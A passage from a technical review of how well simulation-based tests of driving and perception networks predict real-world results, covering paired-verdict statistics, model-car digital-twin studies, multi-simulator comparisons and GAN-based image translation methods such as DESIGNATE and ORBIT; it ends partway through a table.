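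The remaining errors of Church and Nikolian's best system seem to come from exposure. It was wrong by more than 30° on only 13 of the 9,531 photographs, and many of those were nearly black or full of glare. But the laboratory only imitates space, so these figures cannot be used to estimate how much accuracy the system would lose on a real approach in orbit.

All of these networks were trained on simulated images and tested on photographs. Most tests of driving networks do the reverse, and the loss of accuracy may differ between the two directions. Training on thousands of varied simulated images may teach a network to ignore the details of rendering, but nothing in training on photographs from a single camera would teach it to do so. The small errors on SPEED+ are therefore no evidence that simulated images of Tango would be a fair test for a network trained on photographs.

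## How often simulated test results hold on the real system

The satellite comparisons measured the reality gap in degrees of error. But a tester who has to approve a machine usually needs to know whether a test that passed in simulation would also pass on the real system. This requires paired runs, in which the same scenario runs once in the simulator and once on the real system, with the same rule for passing.

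### Reading a table of verdicts

Suppose a team runs 200 scenarios both ways. These counts are invented:

| | Fails on the real system | Passes on the real system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fails in simulation | 30 | 20 |
| Passes in simulation | 10 | 140 |

The simulated and real verdicts agree in 170 of the 200 scenarios (85%). But 20 of the 50 simulated failures (40%) are false alarms, and the simulator misses 10 of the 40 real failures (25%).

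A false alarm wastes time, because engineers look for a fault that doesn't exist and may retrain a network or delay a release. A missed failure gives false confidence and can do much more harm, since it may first appear on the road. A team can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. In the braking example, it could fail every simulated run that ends less than 3 m from the obstacle, instead of only those that end in a collision. Suppose this stricter rule catches six of the ten missed failures but also fails 30 more scenarios that the real car passes. The share of real failures missed drops from 25% to 10%, while false alarms rise from 40% to 58% of all simulated failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend that studies report both errors and state which one a method is meant to reduce.

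The 85% also sounds better than it is. A simulator that passed every scenario would agree with reality in 160 of the 200 cases, or 80%, without detecting a single failure. Cohen's kappa is a common correction for this. In the example, simulation fails 25% of the scenarios and reality 20%, so two unrelated sets of verdicts with these frequencies would agree in 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 65% of cases. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

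(0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

Kappa doesn't correct for the choice of scenarios, which can affect agreement more than the simulator does. Suppose the real car always stops 2 m later than the simulated one. The verdict changes from a pass to a failure only in scenarios where the simulated car stops less than 2 m short of the obstacle. If the simulated margins are spread evenly from −10 m (a collision) to +30 m, this happens in 2/40 of the scenarios, so the verdicts agree in 95%. If a search has concentrated the tests between −2 m and +2 m, the verdicts agree in only 50%, even though the simulator's error is the same.

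Paired runs are also expensive, so the counts tend to be small. If simulation misses 25% of 40 real failures, the 95% confidence interval for that share is roughly 14% to 40%, even if the scenarios are independent. And if a system doesn't behave identically every time, two real runs of the same scenario can disagree, so even a perfect simulator would not reach 100% agreement.

### How rarely researchers compare verdicts

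The 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues indicates how much evidence of this kind exists. They searched the Scopus database for work published since 2018 on driving systems, testing, and the relation between simulation and reality, and found 4,195 publications. They removed those without verifiable peer review, then three reviewers selected 235 studies and recorded what each tried to do, which parts of the set-up were real, and what it measured.

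Of these studies, 179 (76%) try to reduce the reality gap, and the other 56 only measure it. Perception is the most common single aspect, with 84 studies, followed by the driving scenario with 51. The measurements fall mainly into four groups, and a study can appear in more than one:

| What the studies measure | Number of studies |
| --- | --- |
| Sensor data or the output of perception | 107 |
| The driving system's behaviour or path | 96 |
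| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Most of the safety studies count collisions. Only eight of the 235 report a pass rate or how often the automated system disengaged.

Measuring only images or detections doesn't show whether the test verdict would change. Only 61 studies combine at least two of the four groups, and three cover all of them. The survey didn't record whether these studies traced a particular difference from the image through the car's behaviour to the verdict.

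Outsiders would find it hard to fill in the missing tables. 132 studies compare simulation with reality directly, but the comparison may be of lidar points or camera images rather than test results. Four in five studies report no public code, data or other material.

These figures count publications, so they cannot show which methods work. Several papers may use the same platform or dataset, and failed attempts are less likely to be published. The survey also excludes industrial reports, so manufacturers may have far more paired runs than have been published. The search covered only driving. Drones have to cope with gusts and lifts with crowds of passengers, so neither the counts nor the error rates from cars apply to them.

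### A model car and its digital twin

One of the eight studies, *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), provides a nearly full table. It compared the Donkey Car, a radio-controlled car at one-sixteenth scale, with its digital twin, a simulated copy of that car. The real car drove on an indoor track 11 m long and 52 cm wide. The team built the simulated track from a photograph of the real one, gave both cameras the same height, field of view and frame rate, and calibrated the real steering to match the simulated car's range of 25° to either side.

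The car was steered by one of three network designs: Nvidia's DAVE-2, Chauffeur (from the steering experiments described earlier) or Epoch. The team trained each design twice, once on 30 laps driven by hand in the simulator and once on 30 on the real track. Each comparison is therefore between two networks of the same design, and some differences in the results may come from their training. All six networks then drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

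To provoke failures, software altered every camera image before the network received it. It applied 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, artificial fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. With three networks, this gave 285 combinations, and the car drove one lap per combination in each environment.

The team gave each lap a severity score from 0 for a clean lap to 15. A car that left the track and did not return scored higher than one that returned, and leaving early scored higher than leaving late. The real and simulated cars had identical scores in 165 of the 285 settings (58%). The real car did worse in 76 settings, and the simulated car did worse in 44.

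The 58% understates how often the pass/fail verdicts agreed, because it counts a setting as a mismatch when the simulated and real cars failed in different parts of the track. A rough breakdown of the verdicts can be reconstructed from other counts in the study. Of the 86 settings that the simulated car passed, the real car passed 61 and failed 25. The real car passed 79 settings in total, so about 18 of those had failed in simulation. The remaining 181 or so failed in both. These numbers are approximate because the study's totals differ by a run or two between tables.

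| | Fails on the real car | Passes on the real car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fails in simulation | about 181 | about 18 |
| Passes in simulation | 25 | 61 |

The agreement is about 85% and kappa about 0.6, almost the same as in the invented example, but the errors are quite different. About 9% of the simulated failures were false alarms, and the simulator missed about 12% of the real failures. Of the simulated passes, 29% failed on the real car, compared with 7% in the invented example. The main reason is that these tests were very hard, and about 70% of the settings failed in each environment. When most real runs fail, a pass in even a fairly good simulator is weak evidence that the real system will pass.

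The two environments differed most when the software changed the brightness, contrast or colour saturation. The simulated cars passed 18 of these 45 settings and the real ones passed 7. With blur, the simulated cars passed 21 of 75 settings and the real ones 13. With reduced image resolution, the real cars did slightly better, passing 35 of 45 settings while the simulated ones passed 30. Perhaps the real images already contained some blur and uneven light, and the software added more. Stocco and colleagues likewise suggest that the simulator leaves out details that matter for exposing failures.

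The three networks ranked in the same order in simulation and on the real track, with DAVE-2 passing the most settings and Epoch the fewest. But the difference between those two shrank from 20 passes in simulation (38 and 18 out of 95) to 6 on the real track (29 and 23). Three networks would end up in the same order by chance one time in six, so this result only mildly supports using a simulator to choose between versions.

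#### Adversarial attacks

The team also tested adversarial examples. For each network, they computed a fixed pattern that pushes the steering to one side and added it to the camera images. The real car did no worse than the simulated one in any of the 36 settings. Ten of the 32 simulated failures were false alarms. Eight of those came from Chauffeur, which passed all 12 of its settings on the real track.

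Stocco and colleagues conclude that testers can reliably run this kind of attack in simulation alone. Here, simulation would have caught every real failure, but it would also have shown a weakness in Chauffeur that its real counterpart didn't have. The study tried only one method of attack in a few settings, so it can't rule out an attack that works only on the real car.

#### Why the cars behaved differently

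On undisturbed laps, the team found no statistically significant difference between the distributions of steering commands in simulation and reality. But the cars' positions on the track differed, and the real car took a less smooth path. Its speed depended on the battery's charge and the friction of the surface, and its wheels responded to each command with a delay that the simulator lacked. The team would have overestimated how well the simulator matched the car if they had compared only the steering angles.

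Comparing the positions was harder because the real car had no sensor for its distance from the centre line, so another neural network estimated it from the camera images. When the team placed the car at known positions by hand, the estimates were off by 2.3 cm on average. That error is small compared with the width of the track, but it could change the test result when a car barely crosses the edge. With one lap per setting, some of the disagreements may also be ordinary variation between runs.

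#### Choosing which passes to repeat on the real car

A team that can't repeat every simulated pass on the real car needs a way to pick the doubtful ones. Stocco and colleagues selected the passes where the network's uncertainty was above the median. They measured uncertainty by running the network many times on the same image, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and checking how much its outputs varied.

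This method picked out 42 of the 86 passes, including 21 of the 25 that failed on the real car. Choosing 42 passes at random would have found about 12 of those failures. The study reports a loss of "just 5%", which is the four missed failures as a share of all 86 passes, but they are 16% of the real failures. The method still looks useful, though the evidence comes from one track and 16 of the 25 failures came from a single model, DAVE-2.

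#### What a model car can show about public roads

The scaled car drove at no more than 5 km/h, on one track, with no traffic. Software added the fog to the camera image as a filter, so the experiment did not test whether simulated fog resembles real fog. A full-size car also has different tyres and delays, and many more sensors. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a result on a scaled car doesn't by itself transfer to a full-size one.

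The study shows that a pass in simulation may not hold on the real system, even when a team has carefully copied the track, the camera and the steering. Battery voltage and delayed steering also affect larger machines, so it's reasonable to look for the same causes of failure in them. But the percentages don't apply to those machines, so nobody could use the 12% to estimate how many failures a simulator would miss on a motorway.

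### Real, simulated and translated images

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella re-examined the steering experiments of Ul Haq and colleagues with the same model car in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (2023). They had three objections to the earlier design. It paired real and simulated scenes by steering angle, so the paired images could look very different. It used an autopilot's steering angles as the correct ones, though the autopilot often followed a different path from the network. It also averaged each network's error over the whole scenario, including long stretches before anything went wrong.

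To deal with the first objection, they recorded 31 sequences on the real track, 7,906 images in all, and used image translation to give every image the look of the simulator. They then compared the steering error on the original and translated versions. The last two rows of the table show the results when they applied the older method of pairing:

| Network and method | Training images | Average difference in error | Sequences that differ by less than 2.5° |
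| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn, translated images | Simulated | 0.25° | 68% |
| Chauffeur, translated images | Simulated | 0.5° | 100% |
| Autumn, translated images | Real | 1.5° | 39% |
| Chauffeur, translated images | Real | 0.5° | 90% |
| Autumn, older pairing | Real | 2.0° | 74% |
| Chauffeur, older pairing | Real | 1.5° | 84% |

The averages are a little misleading because large differences in opposite directions can cancel out. For Autumn trained on simulated images, 32% of the sequences differed by 2.5° or more. If all of these differences had been in the same direction, they alone would have raised the average to at least 0.8°. The reported average was only 0.25°, so some large differences must have cancelled out.

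Stocco and colleagues conclude that translated images bring the errors closer to those on real images, and their statistical measure supports this. With the older pairing, the error distributions differed strongly in 30 of Autumn's 31 sequences, whereas with translated images none of the differences was large. But most testers start with a network trained on real photographs. For Autumn, giving the photographs a simulated look still changed the average error by 2.5° or more in 61% of the sequences. Chauffeur was affected much less, although it had the larger errors on simulated images in the study by Ul Haq and colleagues. Which of two networks performs better on simulated images can evidently change with a different simulator and training set.

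Each translated image began as a photograph of the real track, so both show the same bends in the same places. The comparison therefore mainly measures the appearance gap, plus any translation errors. It doesn't measure errors in the layout of a simulated scene or the motion of a simulated car.

#### Looking only at the seconds before a failure

In the second part of the study, the team compared offline errors with online failures, separately for the simulated and the real car. They used 72 laps in which corrupted images had made the car leave the track, and four undisturbed laps for comparison. For each failed lap, they computed the steering error over only the last three seconds. They took the correct steering angle for each image from the most similar labelled training image of the same part of the track.

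With these changes, large offline errors and online failures nearly always occurred together, both in the simulator and on the real track. Ul Haq and colleagues had argued that offline tests miss failures because errors add up only when the network is driving. In the new analysis, most of the sequences that led to a failure contained large errors, which suggests that averaging over whole scenarios had hidden many of them.

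The finding is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one. To select the last three seconds, a tester must know when the car left the track, which requires having already run the test online. At its top speed, the car travels up to 4.2 m in three seconds, more than a third of a lap. The study therefore doesn't justify skipping online tests.

Failures developed in a similar way in simulation and on the real car, with large steering errors shortly before the car left the track. This offers some support for simulation, because a simulator that reproduces this sequence can help an engineer find the cause of a failure. Predicting which settings will fail on the real car is harder. In the 2021 experiment, 25 tests that passed in simulation failed on the real car.

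### Repeating simulated scenarios with a full-size car

Testing with a full-size car removes the problem of scale, because the tyres, brakes and sensors, and the delays between them, are those of a real road vehicle. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fremont and colleagues specified scenarios in simulation and then ran matching ones with a full-size car carrying a camera, lidar and positioning equipment. Fremont's team compared the paths of the simulated and real cars and recorded collisions.

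Time on a test track is scarce, so a team can repeat only some scenarios, and which ones it picks determines what it can learn. In the invented table, repeating only the 50 simulated failures would reveal all 20 false alarms but none of the ten missed failures, which are among the 150 simulated passes. If the team also repeated 30 of those passes, picked at random, it would find two missed failures on average, and about 10% of the time it would find none. An experiment that repeats mostly simulated failures can therefore show that a simulator is good at finding real problems, but it provides very little evidence about false confidence.

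Scenarios are also hard to repeat exactly. If a dummy pedestrian sets off 0.2 s late, a car at 20 m/s is 4 m further along when the dummy steps out, which is enough to turn a near miss into a collision. The simulated and real verdicts would then disagree even if the simulator were perfect. A team can check for this by rerunning the simulation with the positions and times recorded in the real test. If the verdicts now agree, the staging probably caused the disagreement.

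Running the same scenario in the simulator and on a track supports a claim about that car in that scenario and, with some further argument, in similar ones. If a simulator predicts the stopping distance correctly at 40 and 60 km/h on dry asphalt, it will probably do so at 50. Track results give much less support for claims about public roads, which have worn markings, low sun, and drivers and pedestrians who react to the car as a dummy on a rail doesn't. Because the team chooses the scenarios, even perfect agreement between the simulator and the track would not give an accident rate.

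### Comparing one simulator with another

Running the same tests in two simulators is much cheaper than using a real car. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) describes how Borg and colleagues did this for a system that detects pedestrians in camera images. They ran a large set of scenarios in two commercial simulators, PreScan and ESI's Pro-SiVIC. The results often differed, both in how the system behaved and in whether it violated its safety requirements. The comparison did not include a real vehicle, so it could not show which simulator was closer to reality.

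Disagreement between simulators puts a lower limit on their combined error rate. Suppose two simulators give different verdicts in 30% of scenarios. In each of these, exactly one of them has the wrong verdict for the real system. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 30%, so at least one simulator is wrong in 15% or more of the scenarios, and a team that relies on a single simulator might be using that one.

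Agreement between two simulators does not limit how often they are wrong. Two simulators that agree on every scenario could both be wrong in 40% of them, because they can share the same simplifications. Only a run on the real system can expose a mistake they share.

#### Digital siblings

Biagiola and colleagues tested *digital siblings*, the method mentioned earlier as a way to filter out false alarms. They examined whether two general-purpose simulators together predict failures on a third platform better than either does alone. The two simulators were BeamNG, which models a car as masses joined by springs, and one from Udacity, which treats it as a rigid body. The third platform was the simulated Donkey Car, so the study includes no runs on a real car.

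The team trained one DAVE-2 network on images from all three platforms so that it could drive in each. A search algorithm then generated roads in each sibling to find ones that made the car leave its lane, and the team ran each road in the other sibling and on the Donkey Car twin. They sorted the roads into a grid by the number of bends and the sharpness of the tightest one, then computed the share of roads in each cell on which the car failed.

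The method combines the two siblings, BeamNG and Udacity's simulator, by multiplying the shares of roads on which the car failed in each. On roads with three bends and a certain curvature, the car never failed in BeamNG but did fail in Udacity's simulator. The product is zero, and the car had no failures on the twin either, so the method removed a false alarm. On one group of roads with a single bend, the car always failed in both siblings, so the product is 1, but on the twin it failed on only half of the roads.

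Multiplying the two simulators' failure rates is useful for ranking types of road, but the product isn't a probability of failure. If the car fails on half the roads of one type in each simulator, the product is 0.25, even though the failure rate is 0.5 in both. The product would equal the probability that the car fails in both simulators only if the failures were independent, and even then it wouldn't be the probability that the real car fails.

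The table shows the correlation between failure shares in the siblings and on the twin. A second version of the network used simulated images translated to look like photographs of the real track, both in training and while driving.

| Predictor | Correlation, plain simulated images | Correlation, translated images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BeamNG alone | 0.650 | 0.194 |
| Udacity alone | 0.583 | 0.077 |
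| Both combined | 0.710 | 0.193 |

With plain images, the combination did best by a small margin (0.710 compared with 0.650), and the study doesn't test whether that difference could be chance. When the team predicted failures from how far the car strayed from the lane centre, BeamNG alone had a higher correlation than the combination (0.621 compared with 0.553). The most dependable benefit of combining simulators seems to be that a team that doesn't know which one is better can use both and usually avoid results as poor as the worse one's.

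None of the correlations was statistically significant with translated images. This is discouraging because those images are closer to what a real camera would record. Biagiola and colleagues observe that the network drove worse on the translated images, which may have made its failures less regular.

An offline comparison of the same network would have given the opposite impression. The pooled steering errors from both siblings had a distribution much closer to the twin's than the errors from either simulator alone, because the network's errors were too small in BeamNG and too large in Udacity's simulator. But this match didn't help to predict which roads the car would fail on.

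The digital siblings study also uses the twin as a stand-in for the real model car. Biagiola and colleagues justify this with the finding by Stocco and colleagues in *Mind the Gap!* that steering angles in the twin and on the real car are statistically indistinguishable. But *Mind the Gap!* also found that the cars' positions on the track differed, and that 25 of the 86 settings that passed in the twin failed on the real car. A failure that both siblings predict must therefore carry over to the twin, then to the model car, and then to a full-size vehicle in traffic. The experiment tested only the first of these steps.

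## Making simulated images realistic with generative networks

Some of the model-car experiments used image translation, in which a neural network redraws an image in the style of another domain. Stocco and colleagues used it to make photographs look simulated, but testers more often want to make simulated images look like photographs. This would let them keep control of the scene while removing much of the difference in appearance between simulated and real images.

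### How the translators work

Many translators are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two networks. The generator produces images. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the discriminator so that it rates real images higher and generated ones lower. The second keeps the discriminator fixed and adjusts the generator so that its images get higher ratings.

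In the standard version, both networks work on the same quantity:

average of ln D(y) + average of ln(1 − D(G(x)))

Here y is a real image, x the generator's input, G(x) the generated image, and D the discriminator's estimate. Training the discriminator raises the sum, and training the generator lowers it. If the discriminator gives a photograph 0.9 and a generated image 0.2, the sum is −0.33. Once the discriminator can't tell them apart, it gives both 0.5, and the sum is −1.39.

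Training a generator against a discriminator is useful for testing because nobody has to list the differences between simulated and real images. If photographs contain grain and generated images don't, the discriminator can learn to tell them apart by the grain, and the generator then has to add it. But this training alone doesn't make the generator preserve the scene. It could turn a simulated street with a pedestrian into a realistic picture of an empty street, so translators need a further constraint.

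#### Paired translation

One solution is to train on pairs of images that show the same scene. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2024) describes how the translator pix2pix does this. Training penalizes its generator for the average pixel difference between its output and the real image paired with the input. Pix2PixHD is a high-resolution successor.

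Few testers have photographs that match their simulated images, but the datasets for training segmentation networks pair every photograph with a label map. A tester can therefore train the translator to turn label maps into photographs, then give it label maps from the simulator. The label map shows where each car is, but not the height of the sun, the density of the fog or the colour of a coat. A tester who changes only these in the simulator gets the same translated image.

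#### Unpaired translation

CycleGAN needs only two separate collections, such as simulated images of one town and photographs of another. It trains a generator A that turns simulated images into realistic ones and a generator B that does the reverse, each with its own discriminator. To keep the content in place, it adds a cycle-consistency loss, which measures how much an image changes on a round trip:

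|B(A(x)) − x| + |A(B(y)) − y|

If A removed a pedestrian from the simulated image x, B would be unlikely to put her back in the same place, so the loss would rise.

The cycle-consistency loss constrains the translated image only indirectly, because it compares the original image with the one recovered after both translations. Suppose generator A mirrored every image and generator B mirrored it back. The recovered image would match the original exactly, and the discriminator couldn't detect the change because a mirrored country road looks as real as the original. Yet every left turn would be labelled with the steering angle for a right turn. A trained CycleGAN is unlikely to make this particular mistake, but a low loss doesn't prove that the content has stayed the same.

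#### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real images. To generate an image, it starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, guided by text, a label map or another image. It has no discriminator, so training avoids the contest between two networks, which can be difficult to balance. However, the model has to run many times for each image, while a GAN's generator runs once.

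### When the image no longer matches its label

Attaoui and colleagues state the assumption behind this kind of testing, which is that the simulator's ground truth also applies to the realistic image because that image comes from the simulated scene.

Suppose the label map contains the pedestrian from the earlier example, who covers 1,650 pixels, but the translator draws empty road in her place. The network correctly finds nobody, but the scoring program records 1,650 missed pixels and an IoU of zero. In a closed-loop test, the pedestrian still exists in the simulator's physics, so the car hits her and the oracle records a collision. Both results are false alarms. Likewise, if the translator adds a pedestrian to an empty road, the scoring program counts a correct detection as an error.

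A translator can also hide a failure. If it replaces a pedestrian partly obscured by shadow with a clear, typical one, the network being tested may detect the pedestrian easily, and the test will give false confidence.

Attaoui and colleagues found that objects disappeared when they tried TACTIC, an earlier method that uses a GAN to change the weather in photographs. The segmentation network had a median car IoU of 80% to 90% on sunny, night and snowy-night images. The median was 10% for rain and daytime snow, but no cars were visible in those images. A tester who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the network performed poorly in rain.

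Distant cars also disappeared when the team used Pix2PixHD. They explain that its training photographs contained no cars as small as a few pixels. An image-translation network can't be expected to render well what its training set lacks, which limits its use for testing rare situations.

### DESIGNATE, step by step

Attaoui and colleagues developed DESIGNATE, which searches a simulator for scenes where a neural network fails after a generative network has translated the simulated images into realistic ones. In their city experiment, they tested DeepLabV3, which its developers had trained on 2,975 labelled photographs from Cityscapes, a dataset of European streets. They looked for scenes where DeepLabV3 segments cars badly.

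The search algorithm first chooses the simulator parameters, here only the position and orientation of the car that carries the camera. AirSim then returns an image of the scene and its label map. Pix2PixHD, trained on the same Cityscapes photographs as the network under test, turns the label map into a realistic image.

For each translated image, the search tries to lower the accuracy and diversity scores. The accuracy score is the network's IoU for cars. The diversity score is 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the image's features and those of the most similar image in an archive of earlier finds. If d is below a set threshold, the image gets a score of 2, which is worse than any valid score.

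A relevance filter also rejects scenes that wouldn't be a fair test by giving them a score of 2. These include images without cars, images in which cars cover 40% or more of the pixels, and scenes with the camera off the road. To catch translation errors, the filter also runs the network on the original simulated image and rejects the scene if the IoU is more than 0.1 higher than on the translated image. For example, it would reject a scene whose IoU dropped from 0.80 to 0.60 after translation.

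Finally, DESIGNATE adds a relevant image to the archive if it is different enough from those already there. Otherwise, the image replaces its nearest neighbour only if the network does worse on the new image. NSGA-II runs this process with 12 scenes for 100 cycles. A run therefore takes about 1,200 renderings and translations, plus two passes through the network for each scene. The team ran each method ten times.

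### The same low score with two explanations

The team also tested a DeepLabV3 network that labels rock, sand and soil for Mars rovers, which they trained on the photographs of the AI4MARS dataset. Its scenes came from their own Mars simulator, and its score was the average IoU over all classes. Lower values in the first six rows mean that a method found harder images:

| Images | Median car IoU, city | Median IoU, Mars |
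| --- | --- | --- |
| DESIGNATE | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| DESIGNATE without the GAN | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| DESIGNATE without the diversity score | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| DeepJanus without a GAN | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| DeepJanus with the GAN | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Random scenes with the GAN | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Real test photographs | 0.82 | 0.44 |

In the city tests, DESIGNATE found harder images for the network with the GAN than without it, which Attaoui and colleagues count as a success. The network identified no car pixels correctly in a quarter of the images DESIGNATE archived. In the Mars tests, however, the search without the GAN found the hardest images. Attaoui and colleagues attribute the low accuracy there to unrealistic images from a crude simulator, and conclude that the GAN prevents failures that would not occur in real use.

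Both explanations may be right, since AirSim's streets are more realistic than the team's Mars landscape. But a low score counts as evidence for the GAN in one case and against the raw images in the other. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether a low score comes from a real weakness of the network or from an artefact of the simulator or the GAN.

Scores on real photographs provide a rough check on the translated images. In the city, random translated scenes were about as difficult as photographs, with average IoUs of 0.69 and 0.71. On Mars, the translated scenes were much easier, averaging 0.62 compared with 0.49 for photographs. Even the Mars images that DESIGNATE selected for difficulty averaged 0.50, so they were no harder than ordinary photographs. Pix2PixHD may draw rock and sand that look more typical than they do in real photographs. Errors in the photographs' labels could also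 explain some of the difference.

The city comparison has a weakness too, because the gap between 0.77 and 0.84 may exaggerate the effect of translation. Without the GAN, the archive kept 1,190 images per run, compared with 721 for DESIGNATE, so it was much less selective about keeping the hardest ones. The car IoU also rounds to 1.00 for at least a quarter of the images kept without the GAN, although the network never exceeded 0.97 on real photographs.

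### Retraining as an independent check

Attaoui and colleagues then added up to 900 images from each method to the original training set, retrained the network for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and tested it on real photographs. For the city, they used the 500 photographs of the Cityscapes validation set, and for Mars the 966 in the AI4MARS test set. If a method's images were mostly artefacts, or if many labels were wrong, they should help little or even do harm. The paper's text and tables disagree on a few of the results, and these values come from its tables:

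| Images added for retraining | Median car IoU, city | Median IoU, Mars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original network, no retraining | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| None, only longer training | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Random scenes with the GAN | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| DeepJanus without a GAN | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| DeepJanus with the GAN | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| DESIGNATE without the GAN | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.90 | 0.53 |

DESIGNATE performed best in both settings. Its median was 0.06 higher in each than that of the fairest baseline, longer training without new images. The city network improved most on the photographs where it had done worst. Its 5th percentile rose from 0 to 0.34 with DESIGNATE and stayed at 0 with every other method.

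The Mars result also supports the claim that the raw simulator images were misleading. The search without the GAN found the lowest scores, but its images helped less than random translated ones.

Translation helped less consistently than the first and last rows suggest. Adding the GAN to DeepJanus made no difference on Mars and slightly lowered the result in the city. Random translated city scenes gave barely better results than longer training. In the city, DESIGNATE without its diversity score reached 0.86, the same as DESIGNATE without the GAN. The large gain came only from combining translation with a search for varied scenes.

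On Mars, retraining also made the network worse on many photographs it had handled well. With DESIGNATE's images, the upper quartile fell from 0.77 to 0.69, while the average rose by only 0.04. The new images probably did not cause the drop, because longer training alone lowered the upper quartile even further, to 0.63.

Retraining can show that a set of generated images is useful as a whole, but it doesn't confirm any particular failure. A network can learn something from an image with an artificial flaw, and a genuine failure may be too rare to change the median. To confirm that the network misses cars at a certain kind of junction, someone still has to photograph such junctions and test the network on the photographs.

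### A filter that may discard real failures

The relevance filter in the city experiment is based on the assumption that a network trained on photographs should do better on a realistic image than on a simulated one. If it does much worse, the translator has probably lost a car. Attaoui and colleagues chose the limit of 0.1 after looking at examples from 1,000 random scenes. They didn't use the filter in the Mars experiment, where they saw no translated images less realistic than the simulator's.

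But a network can also do worse because translation has made the scene difficult in a realistic way. A grey car may stand out in AirSim, where its outline is sharp and the road is an even colour, but blend into the shade after translation, as a real car would. If the IoU drops from 0.8 to 0.2, the filter rejects the scene, even though realistic images are meant to reveal such failures.

The rule also means that an archived image with an IoU of 0 must have had an IoU of at most 0.1 before translation. The network had therefore already failed almost completely on the raw simulator image in at least a quarter of DESIGNATE's city archive. For total failures, the filter works rather like requiring two simulators to agree, and it has the same drawback.

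The filter can also keep a false failure. If the network misses a car in the raw image because it looks artificial, and the translator then removes the car, the IoU is near zero for both images and the scene passes the filter. Attaoui and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may not be fully effective, but cite the retraining results as evidence that it works well enough. However, those results cover only the images it kept, not the ones it discarded.

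A tester could check the filter by looking at a random sample of 60 rejected images, which would take perhaps an hour. If every image was missing a car or had some other obvious error, the tester could use the 3/p rule to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the rejected images were valid tests.

### Testing when the simulator has no labels

DESIGNATE needs a label map both to make the image and to score the network, but many simulators can't supply one. For example, PANGU, which space companies use to render planets and asteroids, produces no segmentation labels. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (Attaoui and Pastore, 2025) describes ORBIT, a version of DESIGNATE for such simulators. ORBIT uses CycleGAN to translate the simulated image directly into a realistic one, and replaces the accuracy score with one of four signs that the network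 may be wrong.

The first score uses mirroring. The network segments an image and its mirror image, and the two results should also be mirror images of each other. If the network marks 500 pixels as rock in one version but only 300 of the corresponding pixels in the other, the IoU for rock is 0.6, and at least one result must be wrong. The second score compares the results before and after adding noise to the image. The third, surprise adequacy, measures how far the activity inside the network is from any activity the training images produced. The fourth is the uncertainty measure from the model-car experiments, here based on five runs with random parts of the network switched off.

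None of these scores can detect a mistake that the network makes consistently. For example, if the network labels a large rock as sand in both the original and the mirrored image, the two results agree.

The team tested ORBIT on the Mars network. Their own simulator gave them the correct labels, but they withheld these from the search. For the first comparison, they still made the images from label maps with Pix2PixHD, so that only the scores differed. They then repeated the searches with CycleGAN.

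| Score that guided the search | Median IoU on the images found | Median IoU on real photographs after retraining (Pix2PixHD) | The same with CycleGAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mirroring | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Added noise | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Surprise adequacy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Parts switched off | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| True labels (DESIGNATE) | 0.50 | 0.53 | not tested |
| None (random scenes) | 0.64 | 0.49 | not tested |

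A search with mirroring found slightly harder images than one with the true labels, which is impressive for a score that needs only one extra pass through the network. A search that switched parts of the network off found images hardly more difficult than random ones, since a network can be uncertain and still right.

The differences were small for retraining. Random scenes gave a median of 0.49, which was 0.02 lower than the median with the best substitute score. Attaoui and Pastore note that ORBIT helped more with the worst photographs. The 5th percentile was 0.11 with random scenes and 0.19 or higher with ORBIT's images. But longer training without new images had already raised it from 0.01 to 0.17.

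The table also suggests that improvement after retraining is weak evidence that a set of images contains many severe failures. The images found by switching parts off were much easier than those found by mirroring, yet retraining with either set gave almost the same result on photographs.

Replacing Pix2PixHD with CycleGAN changed little. Nearly all groups of similar scenes contained images from both translators, so the searches covered similar scenes. However, Attaoui and Pastore warn that a CycleGAN image may not match the simulator's label map, so they didn't report the network's IoU on those images.

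ORBIT leaves labelling until the end. In the first comparison, its archives held on average between 649 and 865 images per run, which someone would have to label by hand before retraining. At half an hour per image, 700 images would take 350 hours. Attaoui and Pastore suggest that engineers who only want to know where the network fails can instead group similar images and inspect about five from each group.

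### Three translators in closed-loop tests

DESIGNATE and ORBIT test networks on single images. In a closed loop, the translator must process every frame before the network can steer, so its speed matters too. *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images* (Amini and Nejati, 2024) compares CycleGAN with two other translators in both offline and online tests.

One was neural style transfer. It takes the texture of one image and applies it to another by adjusting the pixels again and again, which is slow. The other was SAEVAE, their own design. They first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, on images in the target style. It then rebuilds such images well and others badly. A second autoencoder learns to reproduce simulated images in a form that the first one can rebuild well. Its training loss is

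|S(x) − x| + α |V(S(x)) − S(x)|

where x is the simulated image, S the translator and V the first autoencoder. The first term preserves the scene, the second pulls the image towards the target style, and α sets the balance between them. Once training is complete, only S has to run.

Four steering networks drove 100 random roads in the BeamNG simulator, once without a translator and once with each of the three. The lane departures are averages over the four networks, and count every time at least half the car left the lane:

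| Translator | Time per image | Steering error offline | Lane departures per road | Computing time per simulated second |
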